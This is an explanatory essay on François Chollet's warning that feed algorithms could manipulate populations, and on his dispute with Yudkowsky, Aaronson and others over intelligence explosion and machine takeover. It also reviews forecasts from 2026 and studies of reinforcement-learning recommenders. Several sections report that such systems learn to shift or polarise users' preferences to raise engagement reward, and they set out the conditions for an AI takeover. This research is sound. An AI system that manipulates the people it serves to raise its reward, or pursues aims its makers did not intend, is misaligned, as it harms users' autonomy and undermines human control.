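# François Chollet's "What worries me about AI": mass manipulation rather than machine takeover

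## What did Chollet warn of, and why did he dismiss a machine takeover?

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher then working at Google, published the essay *What Worries Me About AI* on 28 March 2018. He worried that a company or government that picks what people see online could steer what entire populations believe and how they behave. This would need much less technology than the danger that writers on AI often had in mind, a takeover in which a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) seizes power from people.

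Chollet created Keras, a free software library released in 2015 that made deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) much easier for ordinary programmers. He worked at Google from 2015 until November 2024. He also co-founded the ARC Prize, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, and Ndea, a start-up trying to build general AI.

The essay came out during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. According to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had helped Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that the company had known since 2015. On 21–22 March, a week before the essay, Chollet posted a thread about Facebook on Twitter. He thought the leak of personal data, which was what made the news, was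 the smaller problem.

Chollet argued that people spend more and more of their lives consuming and producing information online, while AI keeps getting smarter, according to the copy of his thread that Morlock Elloi (2018) sent to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience*. These trends meet in the algorithms that decide which articles people read, whose opinions they see and who responds to their posts. Whoever runs those algorithms has power over people's opinions, and today's AI is enough to exercise it. "You don't need self-aware, superintelligent AI for this to be a dire threat," Chollet wrote, as VentureBeat reported that week.

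The thread was about one company, but in 2019, in the *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he made the point more generally. He said that algorithms are becoming people's interface to a world made of information, and that somebody will control them, either a large company pursuing profit or some other goal of its own, or a government that wants to control its population. Whoever controls the algorithms can manipulate people through the feed, the stream of posts that a social media platform selects and orders for each user, by watching how a person reacts, choosing the next item accordingly and repeating. He granted that the algorithms of the time had no explicit political goal, but a totalitarian government that took over the platforms could give them one.

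In the one-line summary of the essay on his site, Chollet advises developers not to use AI to manipulate their users, but to give users AI as a tool for gaining more control over their own circumstances.

### The case against an intelligence explosion

Four months earlier, on 27 November 2017, Chollet had explained in another essay why he doubted the takeover story. His site lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, but the people who responded within weeks called it "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Impossibility is much harder to defend, and some of their irritation was with that word.

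An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process in which AI improves AI, with each round speeding up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965 (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design better machines, which would far surpass human intelligence.

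Chollet's objection begins with what intelligence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued for the explosion hypothesis for most of his career, quoted the essay at length and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In those passages, Chollet complains that believers in the explosion picture a brain in a jar, which an engineer can keep upgrading whatever its situation. He denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concludes that every real intelligence is specialised, as an octopus's is for being an octopus and a human's is for being human. He argues that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and that children who grow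 up without human culture don't acquire human intelligence. If a mind depends this much on its body, surroundings and upbringing, he reasons, improving the brain alone won't get very far.

Chollet also pointed to people with extraordinary IQs. If brainpower were what held people back, they would solve problems nobody else could and end up running the world, but mostly they do neither. Chollet said in 2019 that Einstein could easily have remained a patent clerk; a great mind has to meet a great problem at the right time. Most human ability also lies outside the brain, in language, books, computers and institutions. No single person could build an AI smarter than a person, though civilisation might over a long time. In Chollet's view, a single AI would be no better placed than a single human to build something smarter than itself.

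Of Chollet's arguments against a machine takeover, the one about self-improving systems in general has held up best. Many such systems already exist. Robots help make better robots, and money earns more money. Chollet denies that any complex real-world system follows the rule X(t + 1) = a · X(t) with a above 1, where every step multiplies the last by the same factor. When one part improves, he argues, another becomes the bottleneck.

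His main example is science, which he treats as the nearest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI, since science yields technology and technology speeds up science. On the podcast he said that its inputs (researchers, computers, money) grow exponentially while its output grows linearly. He cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past century or so. If scientific progress were explosive, the significance of each decade's discoveries should rise steeply, but according to Chollet the graph is flat in physics, biology and medicine. The easy discoveries are made first. After that, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger groups spend more effort coordinating, and the remaining experiments cost more. He had been making much the same argument since his 2012 essay *The Singularity Is Not Coming*. On the podcast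 he added that this was an intuition and "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

### The replies

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, that he was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay. He argued that the no-free-lunch theorem is a trivial statement about random instances of a problem and shows nothing useful about the limits of AI. He answered the point about geniuses by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Aaronson found valuable criticisms scattered through the essay, but nothing close to a demonstration of impossibility, for which computer science has a demanding standard. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who is nearly sure of the opposite.

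Boaz Barak, also a computer scientist, found the essay through Aaronson's post and agreed with parts of it, though he had expected to dislike it. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals change history. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because each advance provides tools for the next. He also argued that simulating a population of average humans, then making it larger and running it faster, would speed up discovery without requiring any superior mind.

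Yudkowsky's answer to the no-free-lunch argument is the most careful of the three, and uses the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. A fixed rule that always puts the chance at 73% does slightly better than Laplace's rule if that is the true figure, but badly if the true figure is 7%. Laplace's rule gets close to either figure within a couple of hundred tosses. The theorem shows only that neither rule beats guessing when averaged over every possible sequence. But the actual world has patterns, and in a world with patterns one method can be far more general than another. A human is more general than an octopus in this sense, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from being more general than a human.

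On the geniuses, Yudkowsky argued that all humans run on nearly the same brain design, so the differences among them reveal little about what other designs could do. Someone who looked only at the cleverest chimpanzees would conclude that no primate will ever walk on the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that had just taught itself the board game Go from scratch and played far above human level within three days, which no human prodigy could have done alone. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner in every game, whereas AI research requires waiting for experiments to run.

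He accepted that bottlenecks slow progress. He guessed that if researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers ran at the usual speed, progress might speed up fifty times. He also agreed that recent scientific progress looked roughly linear, and blamed bureaucracy. But the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite bottlenecks. And a process that must eventually stop can still go much too far first.

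This exchange refutes the no-free-lunch argument and seriously weakens the argument from geniuses. The argument from friction still holds, but its force depends on how much friction there is. Chollet holds that exponential inputs yield linear progress. Progress P then depends on the logarithm of resources R, or P = k log R, and if R grows at a steady rate g, P rises linearly with slope kg. If AI does much of the research and this raises g once, progress is faster but still linear. If g keeps rising as the AI improves, say in proportion to P, then the slope is also proportional to P, and progress becomes exponential even with all of Chollet's friction. This feedback is weak in human science, partly because nobody can copy a trained physicist. Software is easy to copy, but chips and electricity are not, and they might hold g down for a long time.

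### Two claims that come apart

Chollet's 2018 warning about mass manipulation doesn't depend on his 2017 argument that a machine takeover is implausible. The manipulation he feared requires algorithms of roughly the 2018 kind, a lot of personal data and an operator with a motive. If Yudkowsky is right about self-improvement, the danger is no smaller. If anything it is greater, because Chollet described the human mind in the thread as a static and vulnerable system facing "ever-smarter AI algorithms".

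A present danger also doesn't refute a later one. One can reasonably argue that attention is scarce and should go to present harms, but the strength of that argument depends on how likely the later danger is and how soon it might come, which are the points in dispute. Aaronson weighed these priorities in the same post. He still considered authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war by far the most urgent problems, but AI was no longer far behind them.

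Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion only counts against a sudden takeover, not a gradual one. AI that improves at a steady, linear pace can still pass human ability eventually. Chollet said in 2019 that he saw no reason why human-level AI wouldn't arrive at some point, though he didn't think it was close. Slower progress gives people more time to notice and correct problems, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

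When Lex Fridman asked about existential threats on his podcast, Chollet went back to companies and governments. Pressed, he declined to make long-term predictions, saying nobody could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years, which is more modest than a dismissal. Earlier in the conversation he had been harsher, describing belief in the singularity as part of people's identity and comparing it to religious stories of apocalypse followed by paradise. He may be right about some believers, but that has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true.

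### The evidence of late 2026

In 2017 the two sides had little to argue from except analogies, but they now have some measurements. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the work, "with substantial uncertainty", as Salvaggio reports. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also days away from selling its shares to the public. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but outsiders can't check the most important evidence behind it.

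Taken at face value, the figure weakens Chollet's 2017 claim that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". If adding machine labour roughly doubles the pace of progress, then labour was a bottleneck. His broader point about friction holds up better. Anthropic had said in May that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its software, so if progress only doubled, there are presumably other bottlenecks.

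The explosion hypothesis is that each round shortens the next, so evidence for it would be successive doublings that each take less time. A single doubling isn't an explosion, and one estimate can't distinguish growth at a faster but constant rate from growth that is starting to accelerate.

Forecasters disagree about which it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so the forecast shouldn't count as independent confirmation of findings like METR's. The researcher Ege Erdil is more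 cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040. He still gave about a 20% chance that an explosion, which Chollet's title called implausible, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, despite having argued for the past year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a September warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Leading figures at the Western labs are more guarded about speed in a joint statement that Clark reproduces.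 They think it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress, and they ask the US government to support international work on ways of pacing it.

Chollet's side of the argument has defenders too. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against runaway self-improvement. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* comes closest to Chollet's 2017 argument, though it leaves out his claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. It grants that models will become central to their own development and that destabilising changes are coming within a few years. But it argues that an explosion also needs a loop that closes, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency. It expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

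Even if the faster forecasts are right, a takeover wouldn't necessarily follow. It would require an AI that is capable of taking over and pursues aims its makers didn't intend, and people would have to fail to notice or stop it. Faster research makes the capability more likely and leaves less time to deal with the other conditions, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the aims the resulting systems will have. They might stay firmly under their makers' control, which would make Chollet's question about who controls AI much more pressing.

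### What Chollet has said since

Chollet's public statements of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about why current AI falls short of general intelligence and how to recognise general intelligence if it arrives. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of an invited talk, Chollet (2025) wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and by generalization he means coping with what the data didn't cover. In another talk that year, he argued that making models bigger was no longer a productive route to intelligence and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He has also blamed OpenAI for setting back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted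 in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, so he evidently thinks general AI is achievable.

Chollet has also said that a rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would mean real progress towards general AI. The ARC Prize launched this set of game-like puzzles in March 2026, and players have to work out the rules as they go. People can master the puzzles, but Chollet has long held that current models struggle with this sort of novelty, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. Semafor reported that the best models scored below 1% at the time, but several generations of stronger models have come out since.

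Chollet has changed how he writes about general intelligence. In 2017 he wrote that there is no such thing, and in 2019 that intelligence can have at best some degree of generality. His website now gives his main interest as algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction, "i.e. general intelligence". He may only mean the limited kind he allowed for in 2019, but he can't make much use of a theorem that is supposed to rule out general intelligence while he is trying to build it.

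These statements give no reason to think he has changed his mind about a machine takeover. His doubt that today's models are on the path to general AI is about how and when it might arrive, and it's compatible with almost any opinion about what would happen once it did. His site still lists the 2017 essay, with a summary that traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. The site also reflects his 2018 concern about mass manipulation, since it lists "steerable recommendation engines" among the technologies he wants to use to give people more control over their lives.

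## How could a feed steer what its users believe?

Chollet's behaviour loop (watch how a user reacts, choose the next item accordingly, repeat) depends on prediction. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever runs a platform can work out how a user would react to different posts and show the one that would move them in a chosen direction. A recommender system, the software that predicts how a user will respond to items and chooses which to show, can run this loop continuously for an entire population at once.

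In Chollet's main example, a feed's operator tries to use other people's reactions to make a user keep one political belief and give up another. When the user posts in favour of the first, the feed shows the post to people who agree, and their likes reinforce the belief. When the user posts in favour of the second, the feed shows the post to opponents, who attack. Chollet said the user will at least think twice before posting that view again, and may even stop believing it. The operator doesn't have to lie or delete anything. The replies come from real people, and the user can't see that the operator chose the audience.

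The psychology here is doubtful, because people often hold a view more firmly when it is attacked, and someone who stops posting an opinion may still hold it. The first problem is less serious because the loop doesn't depend on any particular theory of persuasion. If attacks backfire on a user, the system can detect that and try something else. The second is harder to solve because a platform observes what people do and can only infer what they believe. It might get users to stop posting an opinion and wrongly count them as persuaded.

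Fridman suggested that an operator could turn everybody into a Republican or everybody into a Democrat, and Chollet agreed. Neither offered evidence of how large the effects would be, and the loop could work as described but change people's beliefs very little.

### The loop as a learning problem

In the Twitter thread that Morlock Elloi copied, Chollet called this "A RL loop". RL is reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. Written that way, the loop has these parts at each step t:

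- The hidden state θₜ is the user's opinions and tastes, which the system can't see.
- The observation oₜ is what the system can see, such as clicks, likes and time spent.
- The action aₜ is the item the system shows.
- The transition P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the item.
- The reward rₜ is a number that scores what happened.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next item from the observations so far. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters, but if γ is close to 1, the system will give up a click now to get several later.

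Steering is possible because of the transition, in which the item shown today affects the user's opinions tomorrow. Those opinions affect what the user clicks on, which affects the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this path formally and call its use "user tampering". The path makes it possible for a system to learn to tamper, but not certain. To decide whether a given system tampers, they compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different items in the same situation, the system is tampering.

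The loop's effect on people depends on the reward. An operator who wants to control users' opinions sets r to be high when a user's opinion is close to a chosen one. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) used incentives of this kind to train some systems to polarise simulated users and others to depolarise them. Sparr said the work wasn't meant to prove that anybody was doing this, or even that the technology of the time allowed it.

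A commercial platform more often rewards engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Any influence on opinion is then a side effect. Clicks are also much easier to measure than beliefs, so this version is easier to build. (Chatbots trained on user feedback face a similar incentive.)

Maximising engagement can have two side effects that are easy to confuse. Chollet talked mostly about the simpler one. He said fake news gets more clicks than real news because its writers can make it as outrageous and surprising as they like, so a system that maximises engagement will favour it, even without planning ahead. The other side effect, changing users so that they click more later, appears only when a system plans ahead.

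### Ten rounds with two items

In an invented example, a system shows a user one item in each of ten rounds and earns one point per click. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, however often it appears. The user clicks on item B with probability 0.3 the first two times it appears, then acquires a taste for it and clicks with probability 0.8 from then on.

A system that maximizes clicks one round at a time shows A, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. It does the same in every round, for an expected total of 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks. A system that maximizes clicks over all ten rounds shows B throughout, because the expected total is 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.8 = 7 clicks. This changes what the user likes, even though nobody at the company had any opinion about B.

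Planning only a few rounds ahead is enough to favor B. Without discounting, B already gets more clicks over four rounds (2.2 against 2). Over the full ten rounds, B has the higher discounted total when γ is above about 0.64.

The system does need to learn, from past data or by experimenting, that people come to like B with exposure. The sums also don't show whether the change is bad. B could be conspiracy videos, but it could equally be chess or jazz, and many people are glad that somebody made them listen to jazz before they liked it. An engagement reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, which seems to me its main problem.

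### The case before Chollet, and the simulations after

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) made much the same argument in *Unknowable Manipulators*, more than a year before Chollet's essay. They treated the choice of posts as a reinforcement learning problem in which the system only partly observes the user's mental state. They argued that this kind of manipulation, unlike manipulation by a superintelligence, was feasible with existing technology. They worried about strategies that nobody intended, and they argued by analogy, without an experiment. A bar owner can sell more drinks by asking customers to buy them, or by handing out free salty snacks. An algorithm that sells energy drinks might likewise learn to disrupt its users' sleep because that sells the most drinks. They also cited a program that had learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner.

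In a paper that first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated how a feed could steer its users. Their system makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Whenever partisan users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

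The system learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, though they got few clicks. For the remaining half it showed left-wing posts, which the user now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use the strategy on centrists because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. It also used the same strategy on users it hadn't met in training.

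Opposition strengthens the simulated users' beliefs, whereas it weakens the belief of the user in Chollet's example. Reading an opponent's article isn't the same as having a crowd turn on one's own post, but the contrast shows how much depends on assumptions about psychology. The polarising strategy also brought only a small gain. A crude rule, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarising strategy despite the small gain. The small gain also suggests that, in this setting at least, a company could forbid the strategy without losing much reward.

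Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a larger gain from planning. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, and made users with tastes in two regions of the circle more predictable and so easier to engage. A system trained to look far ahead scored 7.49 on engagement by driving users' tastes towards one spot, while one that looked a single step ahead scored 5.71. The one-step system pushed tastes the same way, but less strongly, so a short horizon doesn't make a feed harmless.

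Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had chosen by the tastes those users had started with. The one-step system scored 1.99. The planning system, which engaged users most, scored −0.08, so by their original tastes users got nothing out of it. When the researchers penalised the planning system for moving tastes away from where they began, or from where they would have drifted under random recommendations, its score by original tastes rose to 6.21 and engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28.

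In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users are probably more complicated. The simulations are good evidence that a learning system will find a way to change its users that increases its reward, if one exists. Only experiments on real users can show whether one exists for them and how much it would increase the reward. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

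### How far ahead do real feeds plan?

Most large recommender systems still looked only one step ahead in 2025, according to Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *RecoMind*. These engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, say reinforcement learning is rare at that scale because there are hundreds of millions of items to choose from and rebuilding a working system is expensive and risky. They built a reinforcement learning system and tested it on a video platform with 40 million users. Compared with a one-step policy, it increased the number of videos people watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% and the number they saved by 3.69%, which suggests that planning ahead works with real users as well as simulated ones.

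Their discount factor was 0.75, which is high enough for the planner in the ten-round example to choose B. But a reward ten items later counts for only about 6% as much as an immediate one, and the planning stops when the user leaves. The system also trained on a simulator that holds each user's general profile fixed during a session and updates only the list of recent items and reactions. It could therefore learn that one video puts people in the mood for another, but not that a month of such videos changes someone's politics.

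Pinterest has since gone further. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) credit each item with a discounted sum of the user's later actions in the same session, such as saves and downloads. They chose actions that predict whether people come back. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues still call full reinforcement learning difficult to deploy, but they avoid most of the difficulty by training ordinary prediction models on the discounted sums. A feed can therefore take later behaviour into account without using what its engineers would call reinforcement learning.

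One of Pinterest's rewards gives extra weight to items that a user engages with and that lie outside the user's established interests, because the company found that people who develop new interests tend to stay. In the test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest is deliberately broadening people's tastes to keep them as users, though the effect is tiny and the new interest is more likely to be a practical subject such as tiling than an extreme ideology such as fascism.

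The Chinese video company Kuaishou has tried optimizing its recommendations over longer periods. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that aims to increase the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. When Kuaishou ran it on a fifth of its short-video users in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The company considers even these gains large, given how many users it has.

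At X, formerly Twitter, the published design looks more traditional. The company released code for its feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. In X's description, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. The model makes predictions about one post, without explicitly planning a sequence. However, outsiders can't be sure that this describes the whole system. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that releasing part of the code brings much clarity.

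The planning that companies have described mostly covers a single session, with some attempts to look further ahead. These systems target engagement, retention and revenue, and none targets political opinions. A longer horizon would still make them more likely to shift opinions as a side effect, because opinions change slowly and a system that is scored only on the first twenty minutes isn't rewarded for changing them. Companies have a commercial reason to lengthen the horizon.

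### Letting users set the objective

Chollet's remedy is to let users, rather than the platform, define an algorithm's objective function, which is the quantity it is built to maximise. Someone on YouTube might ask to learn about a subject as fast as possible, and the system would then maximise learning, with some regard for accuracy, instead of engagement. Chollet compared this with how people use a search engine for their own ends, according to *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, an account from May 2018.

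Chollet rejected two easier options. The first is for companies to steer people towards something better. Fridman found this exciting, since a feed could educate people or balance their views, but Chollet thought that even well-meant manipulation reflected "a very totalitarian mindset". The second is to let users say which items they liked, as Spotify does. This helps the system predict their choices, particularly if their tastes are mainstream, but gives them no say in the system's goal. He admitted that his own proposal was unrealistic and would probably never happen.

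Fridman objected that a "learning" setting would still hide decisions made by whoever designed it. He asked whether a documentary about the flat-Earth theory would count as learning, since he had learned a lot from one but other people might just be put off by it. Chollet replied that this was mostly a problem of interface design. He said the system should be like a mentor or an assistant rather than a boss, and users who feel manipulated should be able to switch to another algorithm.

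Fridman has the stronger argument in this exchange. At Pinterest, the objective is a list of weights on predicted actions, which engineers tune until retention improves and immediate engagement holds steady. A learning setting would be another such list, and someone would have to decide which clicks, quiz answers or viewing times stand for learning. It could go wrong in the same way, because a system that maximises measured learning over a long period can score higher by nudging people towards subjects in which progress is easy to measure, whatever interface they use.

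Being able to switch is a better answer, because users can then reject a designer's choices without having to understand them. It works only if there are real alternatives and people notice when something is wrong. Chollet's own argument casts doubt on the second condition, because the manipulation he describes is hard to notice and may change what users want from a feed.

Existing controls fall well short of what he asked for. On X, the topics a user follows affect what they see, but predicted engagement still determines the score. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can therefore opt out of personalisation, but they still can't choose its goal. Opting out does interrupt the behaviour loop,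 because a feed that doesn't use personal data can't adapt to a person's reactions, though its operator could still push the same posts to everyone.

Bluesky, a smaller network, comes closer to Chollet's idea. Since 2023 it has let users choose among feeds built by other people, so they can change the algorithm without leaving the network. They still pick from objectives someone else wrote, unless they can build a feed themselves.

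## How was the warning received, and what have experiments on feeds found?

Chollet's Twitter thread got much more attention than the essay that followed it. Nautilus reported that people shared the thread thousands of times, and National Herald's *Google staffer's Twitter appeal to not help Facebook's scary AI research* reprinted the text for readers in India. It was unusual for a Google employee to publicly ask AI researchers not to help Facebook. VentureBeat advised its readers to "consider the source", since Google also used AI to choose what people see, and both companies had hired much of the world's AI talent.

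The writer Pat Kane endorsed the essay in May 2018 in *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, saying that Chollet seemed to be having an "Oppenheimer moment", when an insider realises that people outside need to know the dangers. Kane hoped the essay would help citizens understand these systems and resist them, but didn't ask whether the mechanism Chollet described would work. The essay doesn't seem to have become a standard reference in later research on feeds, though that research is directly relevant to it.

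### Was Facebook unique?

The journalist Glenn Greenwald called the thread "great", but added that Google also exploited AI with very little transparency or public oversight. Chollet replied that this was "the laziest kind of thinking". He argued that only Facebook had an opaque news feed as its product, had run large experiments on people's moods and opinions, was deep in an election scandal and had repeatedly shown its leadership to be morally bankrupt. He said that essentially none of this applied to Google, Amazon or Apple, and that it could apply to Twitter in principle but almost entirely didn't in practice. He told Nautilus' readers, in effect, to judge him by his choice of employer, saying that he had chosen Google deliberately and would have left Facebook in 2017 if he had worked there.

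The obvious problem with this reply is YouTube, which Google owns. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind*, published on 22 March 2018, pointed out that YouTube's recommendations routinely led to extremist content without anyone intending it. YouTube observes what people watch and chooses what to offer them next, which is most of what Chollet's behaviour loop requires. Google's search engine is a weaker example because the user starts with a question. Still, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the order of search results can influence political beliefs. It also cites studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on either Google Search or YouTube, so a platform that can steer people doesn't necessarily do so.

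The Verge also objected to relying on good leadership, because leadership can change. It argued that a single bad leader could turn Google or Amazon into a menace too, and that the best safeguard was regulation, such as limits on the use of personal data or laws against opaque algorithms. This seems right. Chollet had more or less exempted Twitter in 2018, but Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and could then change its algorithm as he liked. By 2019, Chollet himself had stopped treating the problem as Facebook's alone.

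### Is persuasion too hard?

A more serious objection is that people are hard to persuade. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told The Verge about an estimate that seeing one more advertisement shifts the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000. "Persuasion is very difficult," Nyhan wrote, though he allowed for exceptions. The Verge added that party loyalty is part of people's identity, so an algorithm might reinforce their beliefs but would not easily turn conservatives into liberals. It also noted that polarization had grown fastest among elderly Americans, who used the internet least. That trend is evidence about what caused polarization in the past, but only weak evidence about what an operator could do on purpose.

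Multiplying the effect of one advertisement does not give the effect of a whole feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that their participants saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, about 32% of them political, or roughly 2,500 political posts in seven weeks. If each post had the effect of Nyhan's advertisement, and all of them pushed the same way and added up, they would shift about half of all votes. Nothing like this happens, so the effects must overlap, fade or cancel out. Experiments that change the whole feed can measure how much effect remains.

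### Experiments inside Facebook

Chollet thought Facebook had already done such experiments. He claimed in the thread that since at least 2013 it had managed to "control the moods and decisions of unwitting users" by adjusting their feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known experiment on moods, which involved 689,003 Facebook users. The researchers withheld some emotional posts from people's feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

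"Control" is much too strong a word for this. The largest change was about one word in a thousand, and the researchers measured what people wrote, which is only a rough guide to how they felt. The episode is therefore better evidence of what Facebook was willing to try than of how well it worked. But Chollet was right that the users were unwitting, and the journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about whether the study had respected informed consent and let people opt out.

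Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, worked with academics from several universities on a much larger set of experiments during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uivil content on Facebook. The researchers had expected the change to reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, but they detected no effect on political attitudes.

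Nyhan also worked on this project. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and again attitudes didn't measurably change. Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or political advertisements, and Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe the results as "robust null effects". Algorithms have a tremendous impact on what people see, according to UT Austin News' announcement of the first papers, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), but changing the algorithm didn't measurably change what people thought.

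These results support Nyhan's objection, but the chronological-feed experiment may have missed some of the algorithm's effect. While it was running, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary feed, which the researchers were using for comparison. If those changes made the ordinary feed tamer than usual, the experiment would have understated the difference between the two feeds. The participants had also used the algorithmic feed for years before the researchers switched it off. If it had already affected their opinions, a few months without it might not have undone that.

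### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between that feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

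Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction:

| Opinion | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
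| Having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 | −13.0 to −1.8 |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the opposing one).

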